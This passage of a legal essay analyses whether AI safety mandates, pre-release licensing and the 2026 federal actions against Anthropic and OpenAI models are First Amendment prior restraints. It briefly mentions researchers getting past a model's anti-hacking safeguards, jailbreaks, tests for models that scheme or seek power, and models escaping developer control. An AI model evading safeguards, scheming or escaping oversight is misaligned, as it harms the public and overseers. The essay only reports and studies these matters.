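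Users may find it hard to bring that challenge themselves. Douglas held that the student group and its allies could not contest the filtering duty in advance, because they had not shown a substantial risk that any platform would block their posts because of the law. In *Pappert*, users could sue because providers had already cut off sites they wanted to read. A chatbot user who is refused an answer could try the same approach, but would have to show that the statute, not the company's own policy, caused the refusal. That would be difficult for weapons instructions, which leading developers already try to block.

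### Companies as the state's censors

A law can suppress lawful speech through fear of liability even if it is not a prior restraint, as the Los Angeles ordinance in *Smith v. California* did. The ordinance punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them, and the Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction without deciding whether the book was obscene. Justice Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who is liable for the contents of every book will stock only those he has inspected, and no one can inspect very many. He considered the resulting loss of lawful books to be state censorship, even though a private person carried it out.

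Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, has applied similar reasoning to the internet. He uses the term "collateral censorship" for cases where the state makes one private party liable for another's speech and the liable party responds by blocking that speech. In *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014), he argued that governments increasingly control speech through the companies that carry it, and that filtering and blocking systems can reproduce the worst features of prior restraint. A company blocks speech before any court has ruled on it and loses little by blocking too much, and the speaker may never find out.

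Balkin worries less about a newspaper's liability for its own reporters, because a newspaper has reasons to defend their work. A chatbot's developer resembles a newspaper in that its own product generates the text. But its incentives are closer to an internet provider's, because it has as little to gain from defending a single blocked answer as WorldCom had from defending a stranger's website.

There is some weak evidence that companies would overreact. In the Texas case, a YouTube executive stated that the company might have to hide all content mentioning self-harm from known minors, because it would risk liability whenever one of them saw such content. Douglas observed that the executive had described what YouTube might do, not what it was likely to do. In *Regulating platform risk and design*, Keller asked a customised version of ChatGPT how a platform should comply with the Kids Online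 Safety Act, a bill in Congress that imposed duties on platforms' design. The chatbot listed nine categories of content that children must not see, some of which the Supreme Court has held to be protected. Keller accepts that it may have misread the bill, but she thinks people interpreting confusing duties may well reach the same answers.

Barthold's extension of *Smith* to AI companies is reasonable, but it does not turn a vague duty on a developer into a prior restraint. The Los Angeles ordinance punished booksellers after a trial, and the Court objected that the city could convict a bookseller without proving that he knew anything about the book's contents. A similar objection applies to clause 4 of the sample statute, which plainly imposes punishment after the fact. A developer afraid of large damages might install a stricter classifier than clause 2 would require. The self-censorship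 argument therefore matters more to whether a mandate restricts too much lawful speech than to whether it is a prior restraint.

### Four ways to write the mandate

A legislature could pursue the same goal with very different amounts of official control. In the table, "prior restraint" is a prediction based on the cases above, because none of them concerned a chatbot.

| Version | Who sets the criteria? | Who applies them to an answer? | Prior restraint? |
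|---|---|---|---|
| General duty of care | The developer, subject to a court's later judgment | The developer's system | Almost certainly not |
| Statutory list of topics | The legislature | The developer's system | Probably not |
| Agency's live blocklist | The agency | The agency, by choosing the entries | Yes, unless a court has judged each entry |
| Classifier supplied by the government | The government | The government's program | Probably |

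Suppose the statute imposed only a general duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable care to stop their models from helping people cause serious harm. A developer could choose refusal training, a classifier, identity checks for users who ask about dangerous biology, or something else. It would break the law only if a court later found its precautions unreasonable. Judge James Ho, who dissented in the Texas case, read even HB 18 as roughly a duty to take reasonable steps, with no automatic liability for material that gets past the precautions. Such a duty is a form of later punishment. A challenger could still object that "reasonable care" gives too little guidance, especially if the harm is the effect of ideas on readers.

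**A statutory list of topics.** Clauses 1 and 2 take this form. The legislature decides which subjects are off limits, so the law is openly content-based, but the developer still decides whether a particular answer falls within them. The developer can read "practical help in making biological or chemical weapons" narrowly, let its model explain how nerve agents affect the body, and defend that reading in court. But a category as vague as "harmful misinformation" would in effect let the enforcing officials decide which answers are prohibited, as the standards in the newsrack and film cases did.

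**An agency's live blocklist.** The answer changes when an agency sends developers a list of items to block and keeps updating it. The entries might be digital fingerprints of images, names of compounds, or particular claims about an election. An official then decides which particular speech to block, without a court, and the developer must comply at once. *Pappert* is a close precedent. As with a court-ordered filter, a list of image fingerprints might survive if a court had first found each image unlawful. But listing a compound's name would block every future answer that mentioned it, and no earlier court ruling could cover all of those answers.

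**A classifier supplied by the government.** Here again no official reads the answers. But the government has trained the program and chosen how suspicious an answer must be before it is blocked, and it may be able to change both overnight. If Maryland had replaced its censors with a machine that approved or rejected each film, cinemas would still have needed the state's approval for every film, and *Freedman* would very likely have come out the same way. *Mainstream Loudoun* also suggests that a public body remains responsible for a filter even if its staff do not make the individual decisions.

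The government could reply that a classifier is like a statute because it applies the same fixed rule to everyone, without a human censor's favouritism. But nobody can read a classifier's rule the way they can read a statute, which weakens the reply. A developer can argue in court about the meaning of a phrase such as "practical help", but it can hardly argue that an answer scored at 0.93 should have scored 0.89. The government could make its classifier more like a statutory list by publishing the criteria, fixing the version, and letting developers override the classifier, subject to later liability for the result.

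### Training a model and blocking its answer

Clause 1 looks easier to defend than clause 2. A classifier blocks a finished answer before it reaches a particular reader, so one can identify the communication the state has forbidden. With refusal training, there is no finished answer to block, because a well-trained model never composes it. Like Mark and Scher, the Lawfare essay doubts that a model's weights are expression, because no person writes or can read them. On this view, clause 1 regulates how a company builds a machine.

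But clause 1 regulates that machine by limiting what it may tell people. A law requiring newspapers to train their reporters never to write about nerve agents would plainly restrict speech, even though it operated through training and no official reviewed the finished articles. It would also restrict less than clause 1 does, because a reporter could ignore the training and write the article anyway, whereas a model trained to refuse will usually refuse unless a user finds a jailbreak.

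Refusal training also leaves a court less to examine than a classifier does. When a classifier blocks an answer, the developer can keep a record of it, a judge can read it, and the developer can release it if the block was a mistake. After refusal training, nobody can say exactly what the model would otherwise have written. If the developer has trained the model to give a safe general answer instead of refusing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, the user may not even notice that something is missing. Stevens's comparison to unmarked, locked rooms fits this situation better than it fit a library where adults could have the filter switched off.

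A court that follows *Alexander* will probably give more weight to form than to these effects. Clause 1 involves no order, no official and no identified communication, so the court would review it as a content-based law. The argument from *Moody*, that the state is overriding the developer's policy on what to exclude, works equally well against training and blocking. If a court held that clause 1 is a prior restraint, the state could not save it by adding the *Freedman* safeguards, because there would be no blocked answer for a judge to review.

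## Is required testing before release a licence to speak?

A law that makes a developer wait for an official's approval before releasing a model is a licence, and the film cases apply to it if the model's output is speech. A duty to test the model is not a licence on its own, because the developer may release the model whatever the tests show. Bills on "pre-deployment testing" often combine testing and approval with duties to report the results and to wait a fixed time, but only the approval and waiting duties delay a release.

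### Four duties

Testing takes money and computing power but keeps nothing from readers. A developer might hold back a model that did badly, but that would be the developer's own choice.

A duty to report requires the developer to speak. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would have required a public report on each new model's capabilities, restrictions and risks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The developer could publish the report on the day of release, so the duty would not have caused any delay. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois already have on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

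A law might require a developer to file its test results and wait 30 days before releasing its model, without letting any official refuse the release. Courts have struck down waits that short. In *American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee v. City of Dearborn* (2005), a federal appeals court rejected a rule that marchers apply for a permit 30 days ahead, partly because protests often respond to sudden events. A new model is less topical than a march, so a short wait would probably do less harm. But a permit rule can be unconstitutional even when officials grant permits routinely. In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court voted eight to one to strike down an Ohio village's rule that Jehovah's Witnesses and other canvassers get a free permit before knocking on doors, though the mayor's office issued the permits routinely.

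When a fixed waiting period ends, the developer may release the model even if the official has done nothing. Under an approval rule, the model stays unreleased until the official acts, just as Maryland's board could keep a film off the screen by delaying its decision.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discusses a framework that requires testing by a deadline but gives the government no veto. It points out that the requirement is effective only to the extent that the testing agency, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the staff and tools to keep pace with new models. This dependence weakens the framework as a safety rule but helps it under the First Amendment, because the agency cannot prevent anyone from speaking by falling behind on its tests.

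### The case for licensing models

Mark and Scher accept that requiring approval would be a prior restraint but argue that it could still be constitutional. They base the approval process on aircraft certification, staged drug trials and nuclear reactor licensing. A developer would need permission to train a powerful model, publish its weights, or let customers use it through an API, which connects them to the model running on the developer's own computers.

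Their argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of prior restraint. They call an order against publishing a particular piece of research, like the one in *Progressive*, a "classic" prior restraint, and to justify it the government must prove that publication would surely lead to disaster. They call licensing an "administrative" prior restraint, which a court may uphold if the procedure includes the safeguards they list.

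This much follows from the film cases. Licensing a model's weights can restrict speech even if the weights themselves are not speech. In *Lakewood*, the city licensed newspaper racks, and the Supreme Court still required standards for granting the licences because newspapers used the racks to reach readers. An agency that withholds a model's weights withholds every answer the model would have given.

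Mark and Scher's argument is weakest where they claim that safety tests target a model's conduct, such as seeking power or scheming against the people who run it, and that licensing based on content-neutral tests could therefore be acceptable. They contrast such tests with what they call true censorship by DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. They say that preventing a model from giving bioweapon instructions is closer to banning conduct.

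The contrast shows that one restriction is far better justified than the other, but not that either is content-neutral, since each singles out a subject. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned aid to terrorist groups. The government said it was regulating conduct, but the plaintiffs wanted to teach the groups about law and peaceful negotiation, and whether they broke the statute depended on what they taught. The Court therefore applied demanding scrutiny, but it upheld the ban.

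Mark and Scher concede much of this. They expect an approval scheme to mix both kinds of rule, and they see a real chance that a court would treat text-based tests as content-based. They write that watching for biological threats will probably require filtering text by its content. They also worry that a developer who retrains a model to pass a test may change its lawful answers too. In one experiment they cite, training models to write insecure code made them give malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code. A challenger could count such side effects as part of the law's burden on lawful speech, though they do not make the law content-based.

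### Tests of what a model does and of what it says

A test for hacking can be nearly content-neutral. Evaluators place the model in an isolated copy of a company's network and measure whether it takes control of a machine it should not be able to reach. They may have to read the model's text commands to follow what happened, but that alone would not make the testing requirement content-based. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court treated a rule about billboards for off-site businesses as content-neutral, although an inspector had to read a billboard to know whether the rule covered it.

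One way to sort tests is to count a test as about content when the danger it checks for comes from what a reader learns. Testing whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent is about content, because someone has to read the explanation and act on it before it causes harm, unless the model can also run the laboratory itself. A model that can break into a bank is dangerous even if no one reads its output, so a test for that ability is not about content.

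Some outputs fall between the two. Mark and Scher cite *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), which concerned software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The federal appeals court in New York held that the seller had to register with the regulator. Because the seller had told customers to obey the signals mechanically, the court thought it made no difference that a person had to act on them. A government might compare weapons instructions to those signals, but someone following a chemical procedure has to understand and adapt it, and many people read about nerve agents for reasons other than making them.

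A licence that depended on a hacking test would fall in the middle column of the film-case checklist, which covers speech businesses licensed on neutral grounds, so the regulator might not have to go to court to refuse a licence. If the same rule covered all software capable of breaking into networks, including software that doesn't communicate with people, it would look more like the ordinary building permits that *Lakewood* did not treat as licences to speak. A licence that depended on the content of a model's outputs belongs in the first column, which requires the full *Freedman* safeguards.

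### When the test itself compels an opinion

Two appeals court decisions from 2024 show that a duty to assess content can be unconstitutional even if nobody has to approve the result.

The first, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), predates the social media ruling of the same name that Barthold criticises. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to assess each new service that children were likely to use before offering it to the public. Among other risks, a business had to consider whether the service could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". It also had to write a timed plan to reduce or remove the identified risks before children used the service. The business had to give the assessment to the state's attorney general on request, but it did not need any official's approval.

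The federal appeals court for the western states upheld an injunction against the assessment duty. It reasoned that the law forced businesses to express opinions about contested speech, and that the duty to reduce the risk made them censors for the state. Applying strict scrutiny, the court found that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters. The court objected because the risk to be assessed was children's exposure to speech the state disliked, and it suggested that a law requiring companies to measure and report other kinds of risk might not raise the same problem.

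In *Book People v. Wong* (2024), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a 2023 Texas law that made booksellers rate the sexual content of every book they sold to public schools, including books already sold that schools still used. A seller had to weigh how explicit a passage was, whether the book dwelt on sex, and whether a reasonable person would think it was meant to titillate or shock. The state's education agency could overrule a rating, and a seller that refused to adopt the agency's rating could no longer sell to public schools. One Houston shop with annual sales of about $1 million estimated that rating the books it had already sold would cost at least $4 million.

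The court rejected Texas's comparison of the ratings to nutrition labels, which state facts, because the ratings required a series of judgments on which reasonable people differ. It held that the law probably compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, and it kept the injunction against the agency's head in place.

Under the two decisions, some categories of covered content in the sample statute are much easier to defend than others. A developer can report how often its model correctly answered a fixed set of questions about growing dangerous pathogens, and other experts can check that number. A developer asked to report how readily its model produces "harmful misinformation" would first have to decide which statements are false and which of those are harmful, much as the Texas booksellers had to decide what was shocking. That part of clause 3 would be constitutionally vulnerable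 even if the statute dropped the approval requirement and kept only the test.

### How long may a review take?

The ruling on delay most favourable to the government is *Nutritional Health Alliance v. Shalala* (1998), which concerned health claims on dietary supplements. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules barred supplement makers from printing a claim such as "calcium reduces the risk of osteoporosis" on a label until the agency had authorised it, and gave the agency up to 540 days to decide. A trade group called this a prior restraint. The federal appeals court in New York upheld the time limit, reasoning that the agency needed time to weigh the scientific evidence and to build a record from which a judge could later decide whether a claim was true.

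A government defending a model licence could use that reasoning, since evaluating a model also takes expertise and produces a technical record. But the court was applying the weaker protection for commercial speech, to which the rule against prior restraints may not fully apply, and a chatbot's explanation of a tax bill or a poem is not advertising. The FDA also judged one sentence at a time, and the manufacturer could keep selling the pills, while a model licence would hold back the whole product and all its possible output. The ruling also did not give the agency unlimited power over the claims themselves. A year later, in *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), the appeals court in Washington held that the FDA could not reject health claims as misleading without considering whether a disclaimer would fix the problem.

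The length of the delay also matters more for models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the Trump administration cleared the company to launch GPT-5.6 broadly in July 2026, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. A 540-day review of GPT-5 would still have been running then. A court could approve months of review for a claim about calcium, which will be just as true next year, but find the same delay ruinous for a model that its maker will have replaced by then.

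Writing the standards is a second source of delay, because the film cases require precise criteria and an agency usually has to put those into formal rules. Mark and Scher estimate that White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days and sometimes 180, and review of the final rule can take another 90. Excluding drafting, the total is up to 240 days in an ordinary case and up to 360 with a long comment period. They expect models and safety techniques to change faster than that, and suggest that Congress exempt the agency from some of the steps. An agency that skipped the rules would move faster, but it would be deciding without published standards, as Lakewood's mayor did.

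### The federal proposals of late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had three detailed proposals before it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ most in whether a developer must get government approval before release or may release a model unless the government blocks it.

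Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime because no advanced model could be released without approval. Independent organisations would do the testing, but this does not change the constitutional position, because the developer would still need the government's permission. Of the three bills, this one is closest to clause 3 and most needs the *Freedman* safeguards. If a regulator could refuse a model over its answers and leave the developer to sue, the bill would have the same flaw as the Maryland law in *Freedman*.

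The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. That would be an administrative order forbidding a particular system's future output, which meets the definition of a prior restraint in *Alexander* if the output is speech. The statute would also need to define a phrase like "unacceptably dangerous" precisely. Other parts of the draft are much safer constitutionally. CAISI could require a company to keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. Those limits don't depend on subject or message, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

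Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The July version, which Trahan wrote with Representative Jay Obernolte, set a numerical threshold. The bill text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These numbers leave an official far less discretion than a word like "harmful" would. But the definition is not content-neutral, because the first kind of incident it lists is a model's contribution to developing or releasing a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and a model usually contributes by giving someone information.

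The Obernolte–Trahan version also let a judge decide whether to block a product. According to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a licensed private verifier had found too dangerous. Leaving the decision to a judge is the most important of the *Freedman* safeguards, and the bill would lose its best constitutional defence if the revision dropped it.

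A fourth proposal exists only in outline. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a duty of care for developers and a government power to block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have. The duty of care would be punishment after the fact, or close to it. The blocking power, as reported, would leave the developer to start the court case, which *Freedman* does not allow when the government blocks something because of its content.

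| Proposal | Does the developer need approval first? | How could the government stop a release? | What would the film cases still require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes | By withholding approval | A short deadline, and a regulator that must go to court to refuse on grounds of content |
| SAFE AI Act draft | It must meet federal standards | By the commerce secretary's order | Precise standards, and a prompt ruling in which the government carries the burden |
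| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standards | By court order, in the July version | A fast timetable for the court |
| Senate draft | Not as reported | By a government decision that the company may challenge | A government duty to bring the case and prove it |

Hashim and colleagues do not describe the bills' deadlines or burdens of proof, and sponsors can easily add such terms. A two-page amendment on court procedure would improve the MONITOR Act's chances more than any change to its tests.

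Anthropic circulated a draft bill in the autumn that comes closer to what the courts have asked for. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to block a release (Neely, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, 2026). Safety advocates disliked the draft, and Hashim argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Anthropic has said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety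 bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

Some of what the critics object to would help the bill in court. Requiring a judge's order and a demanding standard of proof brings it close to the Pentagon Papers test. But the First Amendment does not require a threshold of 50 deaths, and it does not require imminence at all when the danger is a model that breaks into computers by itself.

### Clause 3 of the sample statute

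If outputs are speech, clause 3 is a licensing scheme in which the agency's decision depends on what the model would output. As drafted, the clause sets no deadline for that decision and does not provide for judicial review, so it would fail under *Freedman* for all three categories, including biological weapons. A developer could challenge it without first applying and being refused.

Adding the safeguards would fix the procedure but not a harder problem. A film board judged a finished film, whereas the agency under clause 3 would judge a set of test answers and, based on those, hold back every other answer the model might give. Even if a judge agreed that the dangerous answers were unprotected, refusing to approve the whole model would resemble the Texas law in *Vance*, which closed cinemas to future films because of past ones.

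The government's reply is stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights than when it runs the model on its own computers. A developer running its own model can add an output classifier or retrain the model, so a judge could order a narrower fix than a ban. Once the weights are published, anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. If tests showed that such a model gave usable help with a pathogen, withholding the weights might be the only effective measure. This is the best case for clause 3, but it covers only category (a) and published weights.

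Category (b) raises a different problem because it covers an image only if the person in it did not consent. Evaluators can test whether a model will turn a clothed photograph into a nude one, but not whether a future subject will consent. Approval would therefore depend on an ability that has both lawful and unlawful uses. Category (c) would fail for vagueness alone, as the Dallas ordinance did, no matter how quickly the agency decided.

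To keep as much of clause 3 as possible, a legislature could require tests for weapons assistance and hacking and have the developer send the results to the agency. The release could then go ahead after 30 days unless the agency had persuaded a judge to stop it. The judge would need to rule within that time, probably on classified evidence about pathogens or software flaws, and the developer's lawyers would need to be able to answer that evidence. *Progressive*, which also involved weapons secrets, lasted about six months.

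## What if officials act by request or export order?

Officials who cannot ban a publication may still suppress it by threatening the companies that distribute it, and since 1963 the Supreme Court has treated some such threats as prior restraints. The rule matters for AI because federal officials began to control the release of models in 2026 without waiting for Congress. In June they used an export order to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later they asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models. An order is plainly compulsion, but a request counts as a restraint only if the challenger proves that a threat lay behind it.

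### When pressure counts as a restraint

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission was responsible for protecting young people from corrupting publications but had no power to ban or seize them. It sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered objectionable for readers under 18. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices. In them, the commission thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation and reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecutions. The commission also sent its lists to local police, and an officer usually visited the firm soon afterwards to ask what it had done. The firm stopped selling the listed titles and returned unsold copies to the publishers.

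Four publishers sued and won. Justice Brennan acknowledged that Silverstein could legally have ignored the notices, but thought few people would ignore a thinly veiled threat of prosecution. He called the system a prior restraint and said it lacked safeguards, because the commission listed books without a hearing and no judge reviewed its choices. The books were already on sale, so the ruling means officials can impose a prior restraint on something after its release. Brennan still allowed officials to talk privately with distributors if the officials were genuinely helping them comply with a valid law.

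In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to Maria Vullo, who ran the New York department that supervises insurers and banks. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but they may not use their office to coerce others into suppressing its speech. In assessing coercion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor considered Vullo's power over the companies, her wording and tone, whether the companies took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not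 been clear enough in 2018.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made such cases harder for members of the public to bring. Two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' efforts to get platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled against them 6–3, without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. Justice Barrett wrote that each user needed evidence connecting a particular restriction to a particular official's pressure on that platform. The platforms had begun restricting similar posts before officials made many of their contacts with them, so the platforms' own policies might have been the cause. Because the users wanted an injunction, they also had to show that officials were likely to cause new restrictions soon.

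A chatbot user who challenges official pressure therefore has to prove both that officials threatened the developer and that the threat, not the developer's own judgment, caused the user to lose access.

### From the June order to the December deadline

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. The model had found security flaws in all major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, many of them responsible for critical infrastructure, according to Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*. When Anthropic wanted to include more companies, the White House refused. Anthropic accepted the refusal, although its legal basis was unclear, as thezvi points out in the blog post *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*.

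On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems were "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order set no waiting period before a public release. Trump stated that nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

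A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5, for a small group of partners, had fewer. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic objected but complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

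Officials acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and used it to get help finding software flaws. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the government's case from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the weakness could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also argued that no developer can make perfect safeguards, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

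The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. It did so after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials early access to its most powerful new models and their safeguards. It had also worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often.

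That outcome resembles clause 2 of the sample statute, although no legislature had voted for it. A developer added a filter to satisfy officials, and users lost some lawful answers. The officials' aim was also unclear. According to a later report by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean much more than closing a security hole.

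OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners, whom it identified to officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a public post. On 8 July, the press reported that officials had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which quotes OpenAI's statements, adds that the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

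In late September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December the White House published deadlines. By 31 December each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

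### The charge of "de facto licensing"

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Critics on the right reached a similar view sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, described the June order as the start of an involuntary licensing regime and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

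In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout praised the June order for rejecting mandatory licences but warned that officials could later use a review based on classified tests to pressure developers over lawful content. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If Sacks's account is right, attackers could have used the weakness while the government was still drafting a rule.

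The charge of licensing is accurate for the 12 June directive, which required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving foreign nationals access. It is harder to prove for GPT-5.6. Under *Vullo*, the best evidence of coercion would be that Commerce had just shown, by acting against a competitor, what it could do to a company that refused. Altman's regret suggests that OpenAI would not have limited the launch on its own. But a company can regret a request without feeling threatened by it, and OpenAI described the limited launch as part of its continuing work with the government. The public record does not include the officials' words, and a court could hardly find coercion without evidence of their tone or of whether they mentioned consequences.

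Causation would be much easier to prove than it was in *Murthy*, because Altman said publicly that OpenAI had replaced an open launch with a limited one at the government's request. A user would have more trouble showing future harm. The restriction lasted less than two weeks, and because the August framework is secret, a user can't easily show that officials are about to delay the next model.

*Bantam Books* also limits how far the administration can defend its contacts with OpenAI by calling them cooperative. Brennan's exception was for officials who help a company comply with a valid law. No federal statute set a safety standard for releasing GPT-5.6, so officials could not have been helping OpenAI comply with one. They could still offer security advice and ask for a delay, as long as OpenAI was free to refuse.

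The auditor deadline raises less concern. Even a coerced promise to hire an auditor, like a duty to test, would be a prior restraint only if officials blocked releases until the auditor approved them.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the export directive in court. Like Silverstein, it complied, and another business sued. Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, which it had built on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On 23 June Legion sued the federal government in Washington, D.C., calling the harm to its business "existential".

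Legion alleged that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the main statute on exports of civilian technology with military uses. It also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which governs many economic sanctions, and the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review agencies' decisions. It asked for a preliminary injunction, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also alleged the causal link that the users in *Murthy* could not prove, saying that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had obeyed under threat of enforcement, as quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

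No court ruled on any of this. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers, reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The administration could therefore issue a similar order without contradicting any judgment.

Legion had a respectable argument about the statute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the directive as an "is informed" letter, in which Commerce tells one company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers, but that none had been this broad. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China,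 yet the directive also covered a Canadian programmer.

The Harvard essay also doubts that using a model is an export. Commerce's rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user never receives the model's code or weights, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government could answer that foreign laboratories can train a copy on a model's replies to huge numbers of questions, which transfers some of its abilities without revealing its weights.

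Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) would have been weaker, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from APA review. The exemption helps the government against statutory claims but hurts its First Amendment defense, because prompt court review is one of the *Freedman* safeguards.

### The encryption cases

In the 1990s the government controlled exports of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. Officials told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the federal appeals court for the western states held, two to one, that the licensing rule was a prior restraint.

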